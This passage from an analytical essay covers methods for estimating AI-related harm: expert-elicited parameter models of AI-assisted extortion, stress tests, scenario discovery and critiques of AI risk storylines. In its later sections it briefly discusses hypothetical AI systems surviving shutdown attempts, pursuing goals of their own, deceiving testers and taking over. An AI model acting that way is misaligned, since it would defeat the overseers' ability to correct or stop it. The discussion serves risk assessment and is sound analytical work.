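Third, the analysts estimate every parameter for a world in which attackers use little or no AI. They rely on past frequencies and incident reports, and at least one specialist reviews each scenario. They need this baseline to separate the harm that AI adds from the harm that criminals would have caused anyway. Loss of control has no such baseline, since it cannot happen without AI.

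Fourth, they look for evidence of how much AI helps. The best evidence would come from experiments that compare people working with and without an AI model, but these are expensive and provide little evidence about the next model. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They choose ones that resemble the steps in the scenario and that the best models are still far from completing. Once models solve nearly every task, the analysts can no longer use the scores to compare them and need a harder benchmark.

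### Asking the experts

In the fifth step, experts translate benchmark results into parameters. The analysts rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask the experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve that task but usually fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to succeed at a given step in the scenario. Each answer gives a point on a curve, and the analysts interpolate between the points. When a new model comes out, they can read a value off the curve without consulting the experts again.

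The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. They first make their own estimates and write down their reasons. Then they discuss the results as a group, particularly where they disagree, and each makes a second, private estimate, which can be the same as the first. The analysts combine the second estimates.

Each estimate consists of the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies within the range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. The first three answers form a three-point estimate, and analysts use the fourth to judge how much to rely on the lowest and highest values. An expert who answers "between 10 and 60 groups" with 70% confidence sees a 30% chance that the true number is outside that range.

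A model can contain dozens of parameters, each with five difficulty levels. Completing one model takes up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the crime in question, and few people do. To save time, the analysts skip parameters that AI could hardly change, such as the success rate of a step when it is already above 85%.

### Combining the estimates

The last step turns the estimates into a distribution of yearly harm. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues fit a Beta distribution, a curve that stays between 0 and 1 and can lean towards either end. For other quantities, such as the number of attempts or the damage in dollars, they use the related PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6.

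This mean can differ a lot from the best guess. Suppose the number of extortion groups is most likely 20 but could be anywhere from 10 to 60. The mean is then (10 + 80 + 60) / 6 = 25. If each group most likely makes 10 attempts but could make between 6 and 50, the mean is 16. If the two quantities vary independently, the expected number of attempts is 25 × 16 = 400, twice the 200 that the best guesses gave. Expected harm also doubles, to $32 million. Analysts who multiply best guesses tend to understate the harm when the ranges stretch further upwards than downwards, as they often do for crime.

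To get the whole distribution, the analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's curves, calculates the harm, and repeats the process many times. Taking all the values in a run from the same expert preserves disagreements between experts, because someone who expects AI to help criminals a lot at one step probably expects the same at others. The analysts can then make statements such as "there is a 10% chance that expected yearly damage exceeds $50 million".

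The simulation varies the experts' estimates of the averages, so its results reflect what the experts don't know. It leaves out luck, such as a year in which one attack happens to hit a huge company. Murray and colleagues say that their method probably underestimates total risk when rare, enormous losses make up much of it, and they recommend modelling such losses separately.

### Three false estimates among twelve

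A specialist who reviews a finished model might approve it without checking it carefully. To test for this, Murray and colleagues sent one of their cybersecurity reviewers a scenario in which they had falsified three of the 12 probabilities and rewritten the reasons for those three to match.

The reviewer objected to all three changes. The team had raised its best guess for the chance that attackers manage to run their own programs on the victim's computers from 50% to 85%. He thought this was "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. The team had also raised the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, which felt a little high to him too. Finally, it had lowered the chance of collecting enough confidential files to blackmail the victim from 90% to 25%, but he did not expect this step to be much of an obstacle.

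Murray and colleagues conclude that their review process works as planned, at least for cybercrime. Other teams should copy the check, but it involved only one person, who knew in advance that the scenario might contain false values. An ordinary reviewer has less reason to be suspicious. The published log covers only the three false estimates, so readers can't tell whether he also objected to genuine ones.

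Together, the first two changes raised the chance of getting through both steps from 35% to about 77%, and the reviewer called each of them a little high. A reviewer like this can apparently tell whether a number is too high or too low, but it is less clear that he can tell by how much. The size of each error matters because the model multiplies its estimates together.

The team also tried replacing human experts with a language model that played five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. Its estimates of AI's effect from two similar benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points, and its reasoning and trends were close to those of one of two groups of human experts. The language model is therefore consistent and certainly cheaper, but Murray and colleagues point out that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

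### Borrowing a distribution

Besides asking experts, an analyst can borrow a distribution from something similar that people have already measured, as Perrier (2025) suggests in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*. To estimate how often an AI-driven warehouse robot fails, the analyst could start with failure records from older robots. The analyst then adds a small probability, say 2%, of a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are not especially rare, to represent failures that older machines did not have. As data on the AI system arrive, the analyst refits the distribution and tests whether its shape is still right.

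Perrier tried this on an imaginary delivery business that forecasts demand, collects goods in a warehouse and delivers them. In one version of the simulation, using AI for all three stages cut the chance of a total cost above 30 units from 17% to 5%. But the average cost in the worst 5% of cases rose from about 50 units to 63, so judging the business's safety by the first figure alone would be misleading.

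These results follow from Perrier's assumed distributions, which were chosen to have better typical performance and worse failures. The example also shows how easy it is to misspecify a tail. For rare, extreme forecasting errors, Perrier used a distribution with a mean of about 3.7, while the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10. Most of the "extreme" errors are therefore smaller than many ordinary ones. Inspecting a few hundred sampled values would have revealed this.

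For extortion, an analyst could start with insurance records of losses from before criminals used AI. Unlike a single figure of $2 million, the records would show a realistic spread of losses, including the rare victim who loses a hundred times the average. The analyst would still have to judge whether AI would widen that spread or only make attacks more frequent.

### Two uses of the same model

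An analyst can use a finished model to estimate how likely different amounts of harm are or to run a stress test, which requires no probabilities. People often confuse the two because both use the same equations and produce a large dollar figure.

Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements. A deterministic requirement requires a system to cope with a specified event, however unlikely.

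An analyst who quotes a result should say whether it came from a stress test or a simulated distribution. Otherwise, a minister who hears that extortion "could cost $2.16 billion a year" may take the figure as a forecast, even if it follows from values that somebody chose for being severe. Readers may also mistake the top of a simulated distribution for the worst that could happen. If no expert considered more than 60 groups plausible, hardly any run will contain many more than that, and none will contain 500.

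### Moving one parameter, then several

The simplest stress test changes one parameter and leaves the rest alone, but an analyst can also change several at once. In the extortion example, the analyst might decide that a severe but plausible year has three times as many groups, five times as many attempts per group, and a higher chance of success at every step.

| Parameter | Normal value | Stressed value | Yearly harm if only this changes |
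|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 60 | $48 million |
| Attempts per group | 10 | 50 | $80 million |
| First step | 0.5 | 0.9 | $28.8 million |
| Second step | 0.4 | 0.8 | $32 million |
| Third step | 0.2 | 0.5 | $40 million |

None of these results is a catastrophe, but changing all five parameters together gives 60 × 50 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) × $2 million = $2.16 billion, which is 135 times the normal harm. The five separate increases add up to about $149 million, only 7% of the joint increase, so an analyst who varied one parameter at a time and summed the effects would miss almost all of the added harm.

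Varying one parameter at a time is still worth doing first, because it is quick and catches mistakes. If a parameter hardly changes the result over its whole range, experts don't need to spend long estimating it. But this method can't show what happens when several parameters get worse for the same reason, and with AI they easily could. A cheap and capable model might attract new criminals, let each of them attack more often and help them at every step of an attack.

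### Starting from an unacceptable loss

In a reverse stress test, the modeler starts with an unacceptable outcome and finds the parameter values that would produce it. Suppose the government has promised to compensate extortion victims from a fund of $1 billion a year. Since the normal harm is $16 million, the fund runs out when the factors by which the parameters increase multiply to more than 62.5.

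Better technique alone can't raise the annual harm to $1 billion, because even if all three steps always succeeded, the harm would rise only 25-fold, to $400 million. Without better technique, it would take 12,500 attempts a year instead of 200. If the steps' success probabilities rise to their stressed values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, about 1,400 attempts are enough, for example 28 groups making 50 attempts each. The government can then ask people who know these groups whether 28 of them could work at that pace, which is a far easier question than how likely a billion-dollar year is.

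Bank supervisors recently tried this on a large scale. In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) told 110 banks to work out which geopolitical events could lower the ratio of their core capital to their risk-weighted assets by three percentage points. The answers varied widely, according to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, and others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine, tensions around Taiwan or cyberattacks. A single official scenario would have missed many of these weaknesses, because the same event can affect banks very differently.

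Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB says that such a bank may really be safe, or its model may not respond enough to shocks. Likewise, if an AI company reports that only absurd parameter values could lead to a catastrophe, an auditor should check whether the model contains the right links before concluding that the risk is low.

Another weak point was that many banks planned similar rescue measures, which may work less well if every bank takes them at once. An AI scenario would have the same problem if every victim called in the same few security firms. The ECB did not let banks assume any new government support, and an AI company could reasonably follow the same rule.

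Usually many combinations of parameters produce the same loss, so modelers have to choose which to examine. In *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026) choose the most probable scenario that breaches the loss limit. They also look for others that are nearly as probable but involve a different course of events. This requires a probability distribution over scenarios, which banks can estimate from decades of economic data. AI has no comparable record, so it seems safer to keep several different combinations than to call one the most likely.

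The limit itself needs care. Hurlin and colleagues meant to reproduce the ECB's limit, a fall of three percentage points in a bank's capital ratio, but set theirs at 97% of the starting ratio. For a bank that starts at 15%, the ECB's limit is 12% and theirs is 14.55%. Their mathematics may be sound, but it applies to a much smaller loss than the one the ECB specified.

### The worst plausible case

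Choosing stressed values by hand leaves room for wishful thinking, since an analyst can always stop just before the result becomes embarrassing. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, let a computer search for the worst case instead. They first limit how far conditions may depart from normal:

maximise L(r) subject to √[(r − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − μ)] ≤ k

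Here r is the list of risk factor values in a scenario, such as interest rates and economic output. L(r) is the expected loss under those values, and μ is the list of normal values. C is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each factor usually varies and how closely the factors move together. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations (the usual size of a fluctuation) a scenario is from normal conditions. The analyst chooses k, and a larger k allows more severe but less plausible scenarios.

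The distance depends heavily on the covariance. If two factors have a correlation of 0.8, the distance is only about 2.1 when both rise by two standard deviations, but 6.3 when one rises by two and the other falls by two, because that combination would be very unusual. Pushing every factor to its limit at once also produces a large distance, which discourages analysts from doing it. Five uncorrelated factors at three standard deviations each are 6.7 from normal.

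Breuer and colleagues tested the method on an invented portfolio of Swiss franc loans worth one million euros. An analyst choosing by hand might have picked a recession in which the economy shrinks by 3%, which is 5.42 standard deviations from normal. For the riskier borrowers, this recession reduced the bank's expected profit from about €16,000 to €15,950. The computer then searched all scenarios no further from normal than this one and found one with a loss of about €98,000. The main danger was the exchange rate, which the recession scenario had not stressed.

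The factors also made each other's effects worse. In a milder search, with k = 4, the separate effects of the exchange rate, the interest rate and the economy explained about 66% of the worst loss. The rest appeared only when the factors moved together. When the franc rises, borrowers owe more in euros, so more of them default and each default costs the bank more.

Increasing the severity can even reverse the direction of the worst case. For the safer borrowers, the worst case at k = 4 was a weak franc, which reduced the value of the bank's margin, but at k = 6 it was a strong franc, which bankrupted the borrowers. An analyst who found the first case and extended it by assuming an even weaker franc would have missed the second.

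The extortion model does not require a search for the worst case. Harm rises with every parameter, so the worst case occurs when each one is at the top of its range. A search becomes useful when a model includes reactions. For example, a wave of small attacks might lead companies to improve their defences, and a moderate number of attacks could then do more damage than a large number.

Analysts often stress only a few factors and leave the others at their normal values. Breuer and colleagues show that a scenario is more plausible when the other factors take the values one would expect given the stressed ones. If the number of extortion groups triples because AI has made the crime easier, it would be odd to assume that every step is as hard as before.

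The covariance matrix is hard to estimate for AI. Breuer and colleagues estimate theirs from a model fitted to economic history, but nobody has a long record of how AI-assisted attacks, criminals' skills and defences vary together. Experts could guess the entries, but k would then measure distance from their guesses. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) describes a way to go beyond past experience by pushing observed cases to greater extremes while preserving the patterns that cause large losses, but this also requires observed cases to start from. Until AI incidents are common enough to supply them, it is probably more honest to give plain ranges with written reasons than a precise distance.

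### Running thousands of cases

In robust decision making, which does not use this distance, analysts take a proposed policy, run a model thousands of times with different parameter values, and look for the conditions under which the policy fails. The aim is to make better decisions rather than better predictions (Lempert 2025, *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*).

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes this work as a cycle. Decision-makers first set out their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then generate the cases and look for clusters in which an option fails. The decision-makers either improve that option or weigh its weaknesses against those of the alternatives. The cycle repeats until the decision-makers settle on a strategy that does reasonably well across many futures.

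Finding the clusters is called scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) uses "scenario" for a set of future conditions in which a policy misses its goals. Such a scenario is a region of a model's parameter space and doesn't include a storyline's chain of events. Lempert (2020) argues that scenarios should come from this kind of analysis because experts who pick them in advance tend to be biased and may choose ones that have little to do with the decision.

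The extortion example is small enough to do by hand. Give each of the five parameters in the table either its normal or its stressed value, and keep the damage at $2 million. This makes 2⁵ = 32 cases. The policy is the government's $1 billion fund, and it fails in only three of them:

- all five parameters are at their stressed values ($2.16 billion);
- all except the first step are ($1.2 billion);
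- all except the second step are ($1.08 billion).

The number of groups, the number of attempts and the third step are therefore at their stressed values in every failure. Four of the 32 cases have all three stressed values, and the fund fails in three of them. Analysts describe such a region by its coverage, the share of all failures that it contains (here 100%), and its density, the share of its cases that are failures (here 75%). With thousands of cases and dozens of parameters, they use an algorithm to find such regions. One common type starts with all the cases and repeatedly removes a slice that contains few failures, until the remaining region consists mostly of failures.

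A government can use the region to choose between measures. If better defences kept the third step at 0.2, the worst remaining case would cost $864 million and the fund would survive. A campaign that halved the stressed number of attempts, from 50 to 25 per group, would not be enough, because the worst case would still cost $1.08 billion. A government with money for only one of these should look at the third step first. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of how likely a bad year is.

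This advice depends on the ranges. If the damage per success rose from $2 million to $2.4 million, the worst case would cost about $1.04 billion even with the improved defences, more than the fund could cover. The government should therefore test different damage figures as well before it commits. Three failures in 32 cases also do not imply a 9% chance of failure, because the analyst chose the cases to cover the possibilities, and some may be far more likely than others.

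Analysts already use scenario discovery in climate policy and water management, according to Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery*. A 2026 project proposal would apply it, along with robust decision making, to AI governance, where the proposal's author had not seen anyone use either method. The project would build an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures, including shocks such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Think tanks would adapt the model to their own work and use it to find the futures in which their strategies fail. They would then agree on signposts for those futures, which are events that trigger a plan they have already prepared.

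The proposal's most convincing argument is about preparing for surprises. It compares ordinary scenario planning to a board game player who works out the most likely game in full and has to improvise after the opponent's first unusual move. If the player instead tests a general strategy against a huge number of games, they can find the positions it handles badly and prepare for them.

Nobody knows yet whether this would work for AI policy. Companies and governments keep much of what they do secret, so a signpost may become visible only when it is too late to prepare. Think tanks would need staff with the time and skill to run the model, and their interest in it is an assumption to check before anyone builds it. If many think tanks adapted the same model, they would share its blind spots, whereas their mistakes now differ.

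## What storylines leave unstated

A critic who doubts that 20 extortion groups are active can change that number in the model and see how the estimated harm changes. If a company in a storyline hesitates for five days, a reader who doubts that detail can reject it but can't calculate how a different delay would change the harm.

A finished story usually doesn't show how likely each step is, which details the ending depends on, which alternative events the writer dropped, or which beliefs the writer never thought to question. A reviewer can uncover most of this, but needs a different method for each of the four.

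### How likely each step is

If a storyline has ten steps, each with a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, even though most readers would call every step likely. At 0.9 per step the chance is 0.35, and at 0.7 it is less than 0.03. Two reviewers who both call each step likely, one meaning 0.9 and the other 0.7, can therefore differ by a factor of twelve on the probability of the whole storyline.

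The probability of a step can depend on the steps before it. A hospital is very unlikely to run out of medicines on an ordinary day, but in the health ministry's storyline it is almost certain to, because by then the ordering system has been down for as long as the stocks last. A reviewer who used the probability for an ordinary day would judge the story far less likely than it is.

A reviewer can find the hidden probabilities by asking the author to estimate the probability of the whole story, then of each step given the ones before, and multiplying the step estimates. If the author says 40% for the whole and the steps come to 11%, at least one of the answers is wrong, and finding out which is more useful than having either number. It may help to ask about frequencies, such as how many of 100 companies in this position would wait five days. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*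 describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many errors about probability disappear when people think in frequencies. The wording may help less here, because the 100 companies are imaginary.

Some authors, such as Shepherd and colleagues, refuse on principle to give probabilities. They can still rank their steps from most to least likely, so the reviewer knows where to start.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

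Adding an event to a story can never make the story more probable, but it often makes it more convincing. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, and they published the results in 1983. Most of the participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would suspend relations. That average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. (Both are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

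The same forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance by itself and 0.36% when the question also mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices. In a separate test with 245 students, the estimated probability was 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1% for such a flood after an earthquake in California.

Each person saw only one version of a question, so no forecaster contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may also have reminded people of a real route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was the worse estimate. The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was closer to the truth. Likewise, a reviewer who feels more worried after reading a storyline may not know whether it showed them something they had failed to imagine or was just vivid.

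Motives are particularly persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about a meek importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and asked them to rank the conclusions the police might reach by likelihood. One was that he had killed an employee. Half the students read a version that added a motive, which was to stop the employee talking to the police. Of those students, 50% ranked the killing as more likely than the man being a drug addict, compared with 23% of the others.

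This is awkward for storyline writers, because they have to supply motives in order to check incentives. When the ministry's planner explained the company's five-day delay by a shared cloud account, the story became more coherent, but a delay for that reason is less probable than a delay for any reason at all. The planner still needs the explanation, since the ministry can't do anything about an unexplained delay, but shouldn't treat it as evidence that the delay would happen.

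A story can have this effect even without a good explanation. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought him more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking some of the students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a leading college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of its season record did not differ.

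Reynolds lists several other studies with similar results. In one, people who imagined being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Repeating the exercise can strengthen the effect, which suggests that an author who has spent months redrafting a storyline is the person most likely to overestimate how likely it is.

The political scientist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on experts, who imagined ways in which Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158% afterwards. LeCompte adds, in a review of Tetlock's 2005 book (both are titled *Expert Political Judgment*), that the effect grew with detail and was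 greater for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. It was also greater among the open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters. Caplan reports that the exercise also made forecasts less accurate, though LeCompte calls the evidence for this limited.

A later study that Tetlock took part in had a more encouraging result. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly gave some forecasters about 45 minutes of scenario training. It taught them to imagine more futures, but also warned them against giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. In the tournament's first year, these forecasters were more accurate than those without training. Forecasters trained in probability, who learned among other things to start from how often similar events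 had happened, did better still. The tournament's questions stayed open for about 102 days on average, so the benefit may not extend to catastrophes that are years away. A reviewer can still easily apply the warning by asking the author to list all the possible endings, including "none of these", give each a probability, and check that the total doesn't exceed 100%.

### Which details the ending depends on

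In a story, a guess reads just like a well-supported claim. The AI Futures Project admits this about its own method, noting that it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Readers also can't tell which details are "load-bearing", so they may spend their time arguing about trivial ones.

A reviewer can find out which details matter by changing them one at a time and following the story to its end. In the ministry's storyline, the harm depends on the shared account and on the supplier's failure to revoke the agents' access, as the planner already found. The region and the type of update make no difference. The stocks also matter. If the hospitals had two weeks of medicines instead of six days, they would run out on Day 17 instead of Day 9, giving the engineers eight more days to find a solution. The ministry should therefore look for evidence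 on accounts, stocks and access, and needn't worry about much else in the story.

The same exercise shows how much the writer has relied on coincidence. An ending that still happens after most changes to the story deserves more attention than one that requires three unrelated people to make a mistake in the same week.

### Which branches the writer dropped

CFG published the rules by which it discarded combinations of factors, but most writers leave no such record. *AI 2027*, for instance, discarded whole drafts, and the final version doesn't show how their stories unfolded. A reviewer can ask for the discarded drafts, or give the first half of a storyline to several people who haven't read the rest and ask them to continue it. If most of them have the company close its cloud account on Day 4, the author needs to explain why the storyline goes differently.

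Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability from scenarios tend to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan that works. They underrate an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A story about an AI takeover may follow the system's plan from one success to the next and leave out the many dull things that could ruin it, such as a late delivery or an accountant who queries an invoice. An account of how a company's safeguards would catch a dangerous system is open to the same objection, and the failures it omits are the ones that matter. In both cases, the reviewer can list a few ordinary ways in which each step could fail.

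For storylines that recommend a policy, the AI Futures Project also suggests asking how much the author had to change the most likely story for the policy to make a difference. If the author had to change it a lot, they probably left out the branches in which the policy achieves nothing.

### Which beliefs nobody questioned

An author can list the branches they discarded, but not beliefs they have never noticed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for such beliefs in the academic literature on existential risk from AI, meaning threats to humanity as a whole. In September 2024 they searched two large scholarly databases and found 233 items. Removing duplicates and papers not mainly about the subject left 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a shared list of questions.

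Almost all the papers had AI become more capable without discussing what its development depends on, such as investment, access to chips or who owns the data centres. Many moved from existing AI to AGI without properly defining AGI. A considerable share linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious, self-aware or autonomous, often without explaining how this would happen. Bareis and colleagues are just as critical of papers that put numbers on the risk, because they think calculations give speculation an air of objectivity. They conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to something policymakers should prioritise.

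That conclusion is less well supported than the finding that the papers left a lot out. Bareis and colleagues mostly write "many" or "a considerable proportion" without giving counts, so a reader can't tell whether a belief appeared in 20 papers or 60. They searched before *AI 2027* came out, and they excluded the blogs and books where much of this debate takes place. *AI 2027* does deal with computing power, espionage and the rivalry between the United States and China. A loss-of-control story also doesn't need conscious machines. The ministry's agents keep reinstalling a faulty update only because they have not finished their task.

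Sceptics have unexamined beliefs too. Bareis and colleagues approve of a paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad argued that slower growth in hardware and falling research productivity would hold AI back. CFG's Plateau storyline relied on a similar expectation of limits, which events have already contradicted.

The review ends with a checklist for assessing a storyline. Does the subject change from AI to AGI partway through? Does the author assume that capability growth will stay steady, accelerate, or depend on events? Does the storyline cover ownership, infrastructure and regulation? Does the author or the author's employer gain from attention to the risk? Such a gain can't show that a claim is false, but it may explain why nobody inside an organisation challenged it.

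Reviewers can also compare several storylines by the same author and look for what never changes. Both endings of *AI 2027*, for example, start with one American company in the lead. Whatever stays the same in every version is either well established or something the author has never doubted, and a reader from another field or country is more likely to notice which.

### What defenders of storylines reply

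The most common defence is that a storyline is not a forecast. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) reports that scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to judge them by anything but plausibility. A ministry that uses a storyline to rehearse an emergency doesn't need it to be probable, and an 11% chance of a disaster would be a very good reason to rehearse anyway. But the defence doesn't apply when somebody uses the same story to argue that the disaster is likely, or to *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project calls a "descriptive forecast".

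Defenders also point out that many paths can lead to the same outcome. A beginner playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can be sure of losing but can't predict his moves. If five independent paths to a catastrophe each have a probability of 0.11, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 0.44. Refuting one story therefore does little to show that the risk is low. Critics also underestimate the risk when they multiply in the probabilities of stages that the harm doesn't require.

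This reply is partly right, but the paths are rarely independent. If all five require AI agents to survive an attempt to shut them down, and the chance of that is 0.2, then the chance that at least one path happens can't exceed 0.2. Adding more paths with the same requirement doesn't raise that limit. The chess comparison also applies only if the AI system already has a full set of pieces. In reality it would need money, computers and access to equipment, and a storyline should explain how it gets them.

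The AI Futures Project argues instead that abstract proposals leave more unstated than stories do. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may have no idea what that would involve, and trying to write it as a story would reveal this. The project also considers laws that make AI companies liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, the leading company suspects that its best system has goals of its own, while a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The company must either shut the system down and lose its lead or carry on and risk losing control. It is hard to see what a liability law would change at that point, although it might have prevented some risky releases earlier. A supporter of liability can reply that misuse is the greater danger and that the courts would still be working in that case, which would at least show both sides what they disagree about.

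This seems right about the comparison with vague arguments, and the project acknowledges the drawbacks of writing scenarios. Policymakers can read a list of principles much faster than a story. Being specific may also make writers more confident, even though they skipped over parts that still confuse them. The project thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring, which means treating one story as the future and planning only for that. It warns that even a writer's best guess may not be very likely, and that writing a future out in detail can lead the writer to overestimate its likelihood. The project therefore wants to write many scenarios with different starting conditions, and recommends policies that would work in most of them.

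### How two AI storylines have fared

Two well-known AI storylines are now old enough to compare with events. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes 2022 to 2026 year by year. He anticipated the spread of chatbots, models that reason step by step before they answer, and the use of more computing power when answering. Some of his predictions were too cautious. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero already ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022.

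That is an impressive record for a five-year story about technology, though people remember the story partly because it did well. A fair test of the method would also have to include the many other stories from 2021 that people have forgotten.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the first part of its own *AI 2027*. It found that most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule, but that measurable progress had been slower, at very roughly 65% of the story's pace, which made the story look too fast. The project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, sharply changed its forecasts. Until then, even the update's forecaster with the shortest timeline had given only even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all of the update's forecasters consider 2027 likely, barring a substantial and deliberate slowdown.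 They base this mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already accelerating research at one company. The update makes the dates in *AI 2027* look reasonable again, but it is a new forecast by the same group, so it doesn't confirm the story's predictions.

The record is good reason to take these writers seriously about capabilities, but it is much weaker evidence about the catastrophe. The two endings of *AI 2027* share nearly the same opening, so every prediction that comes true before they separate supports both equally. To favour one ending, a reader needs evidence that would be surprising if the other were true, such as evidence on whether AI systems deceive their testers or whether a company would stop using a system it distrusted. *What 2026 Looks Like* can't help with this, because Kokotajlo ended the story before any catastrophe.

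When predictions about capabilities come true, the later events still become more likely, because fewer steps remain that could fail. In the ten-step story, the chance of reaching the end was 0.11. Once the first four steps have happened, it is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, even though nobody has learned anything new about the last six. A reviewer who returns to a storyline after a year should first update the probability this way, and then ask whether 0.8 was the right estimate for each remaining step.

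## What parameter models leave unstated

A sceptical reader can change any number in a parameter model, which makes the model look more open to challenge than it is. Changing the numbers does not change the model's structural assumptions.

Parameter models often leave five assumptions unstated: that the list of events is complete, that the steps are independent, that the ranges are wide enough, that attackers and defenders do not adapt, and that the experts' estimates are informative.

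### Events that the model leaves out

In the extortion model, criminals attack one organisation at a time. Suppose they could also break into a software supplier and, through it, lock the computers of 1,000 customers at once. If this happened once in 20 years on average and cost each customer $2 million, it would add 0.05 × 1,000 × $2 million = $100 million to the expected yearly harm, about six times the model's estimate of $16 million. An analyst could not discover this extra harm by running the original model more times, because none of its parameters represents a supplier.

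Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and published the findings in September 2026. One view from the workshop was that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, because each covers only some of the ways AI could cause harm. Nobody has an objective test of how many scenarios are enough. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has established lists of attack types, and loss of control has no past cases to start from.

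A lower bound can still help rank safeguards, but it can't show that a risk is below a legal limit. A model's total may also not be a true lower bound, because its estimates for the scenarios it includes may be too high. For example, a model that omits half of the harm and estimates the other half at three times its true size gives a total 1.5 times the true figure.

A reviewer can look for missing events by counting how many of last year's real incidents the model can represent. The reviewer can also ask two people who haven't seen the model to each list the ways the harm could happen. Suppose one lists 12, the other lists 10, and six appear on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's pathways. If that person also found about half of all pathways, there are about 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different pathways, so about four are missing from both. The true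 number is probably higher, because some pathways are hard for anyone to think of. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way.

### Steps that succeed together

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an analyst gives each a 0.3 chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or about once in 400 attempts.

Now suppose that 0.3 is the average of two equally likely possibilities. In one, AI has become good at this kind of work and every step succeeds with probability 0.5. In the other it hasn't, and every step succeeds with probability 0.1. The attack then succeeds with probability

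½ × 0.5⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 0.0156

This is about once in 64 attempts, more than six times as often. An expert who looked at each step separately would not notice the difference, because each step still averages 0.3.

AI capabilities are probably correlated, since training that improves a model at one technical task usually helps with others. Jackson and colleagues give the example that a model useful for writing malware is probably also useful for avoiding detection. They report that most current risk models still assume independence, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

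Analysts can reduce the problem by asking how likely each step is once the earlier ones have succeeded, as Murray and colleagues do. In the example, the correct answers are 0.3, 0.43, 0.48, 0.50 and 0.50, because each success makes it more likely that the attacker has the capable AI. If an expert answers 0.3 all five times, the reviewer should ask whether the expert took the earlier successes into account. Murray and colleagues also fix the AI model's ability in each question. This removes some of the shared uncertainty, but the attackers' own skill and the victims' defences can still affect several steps at once.

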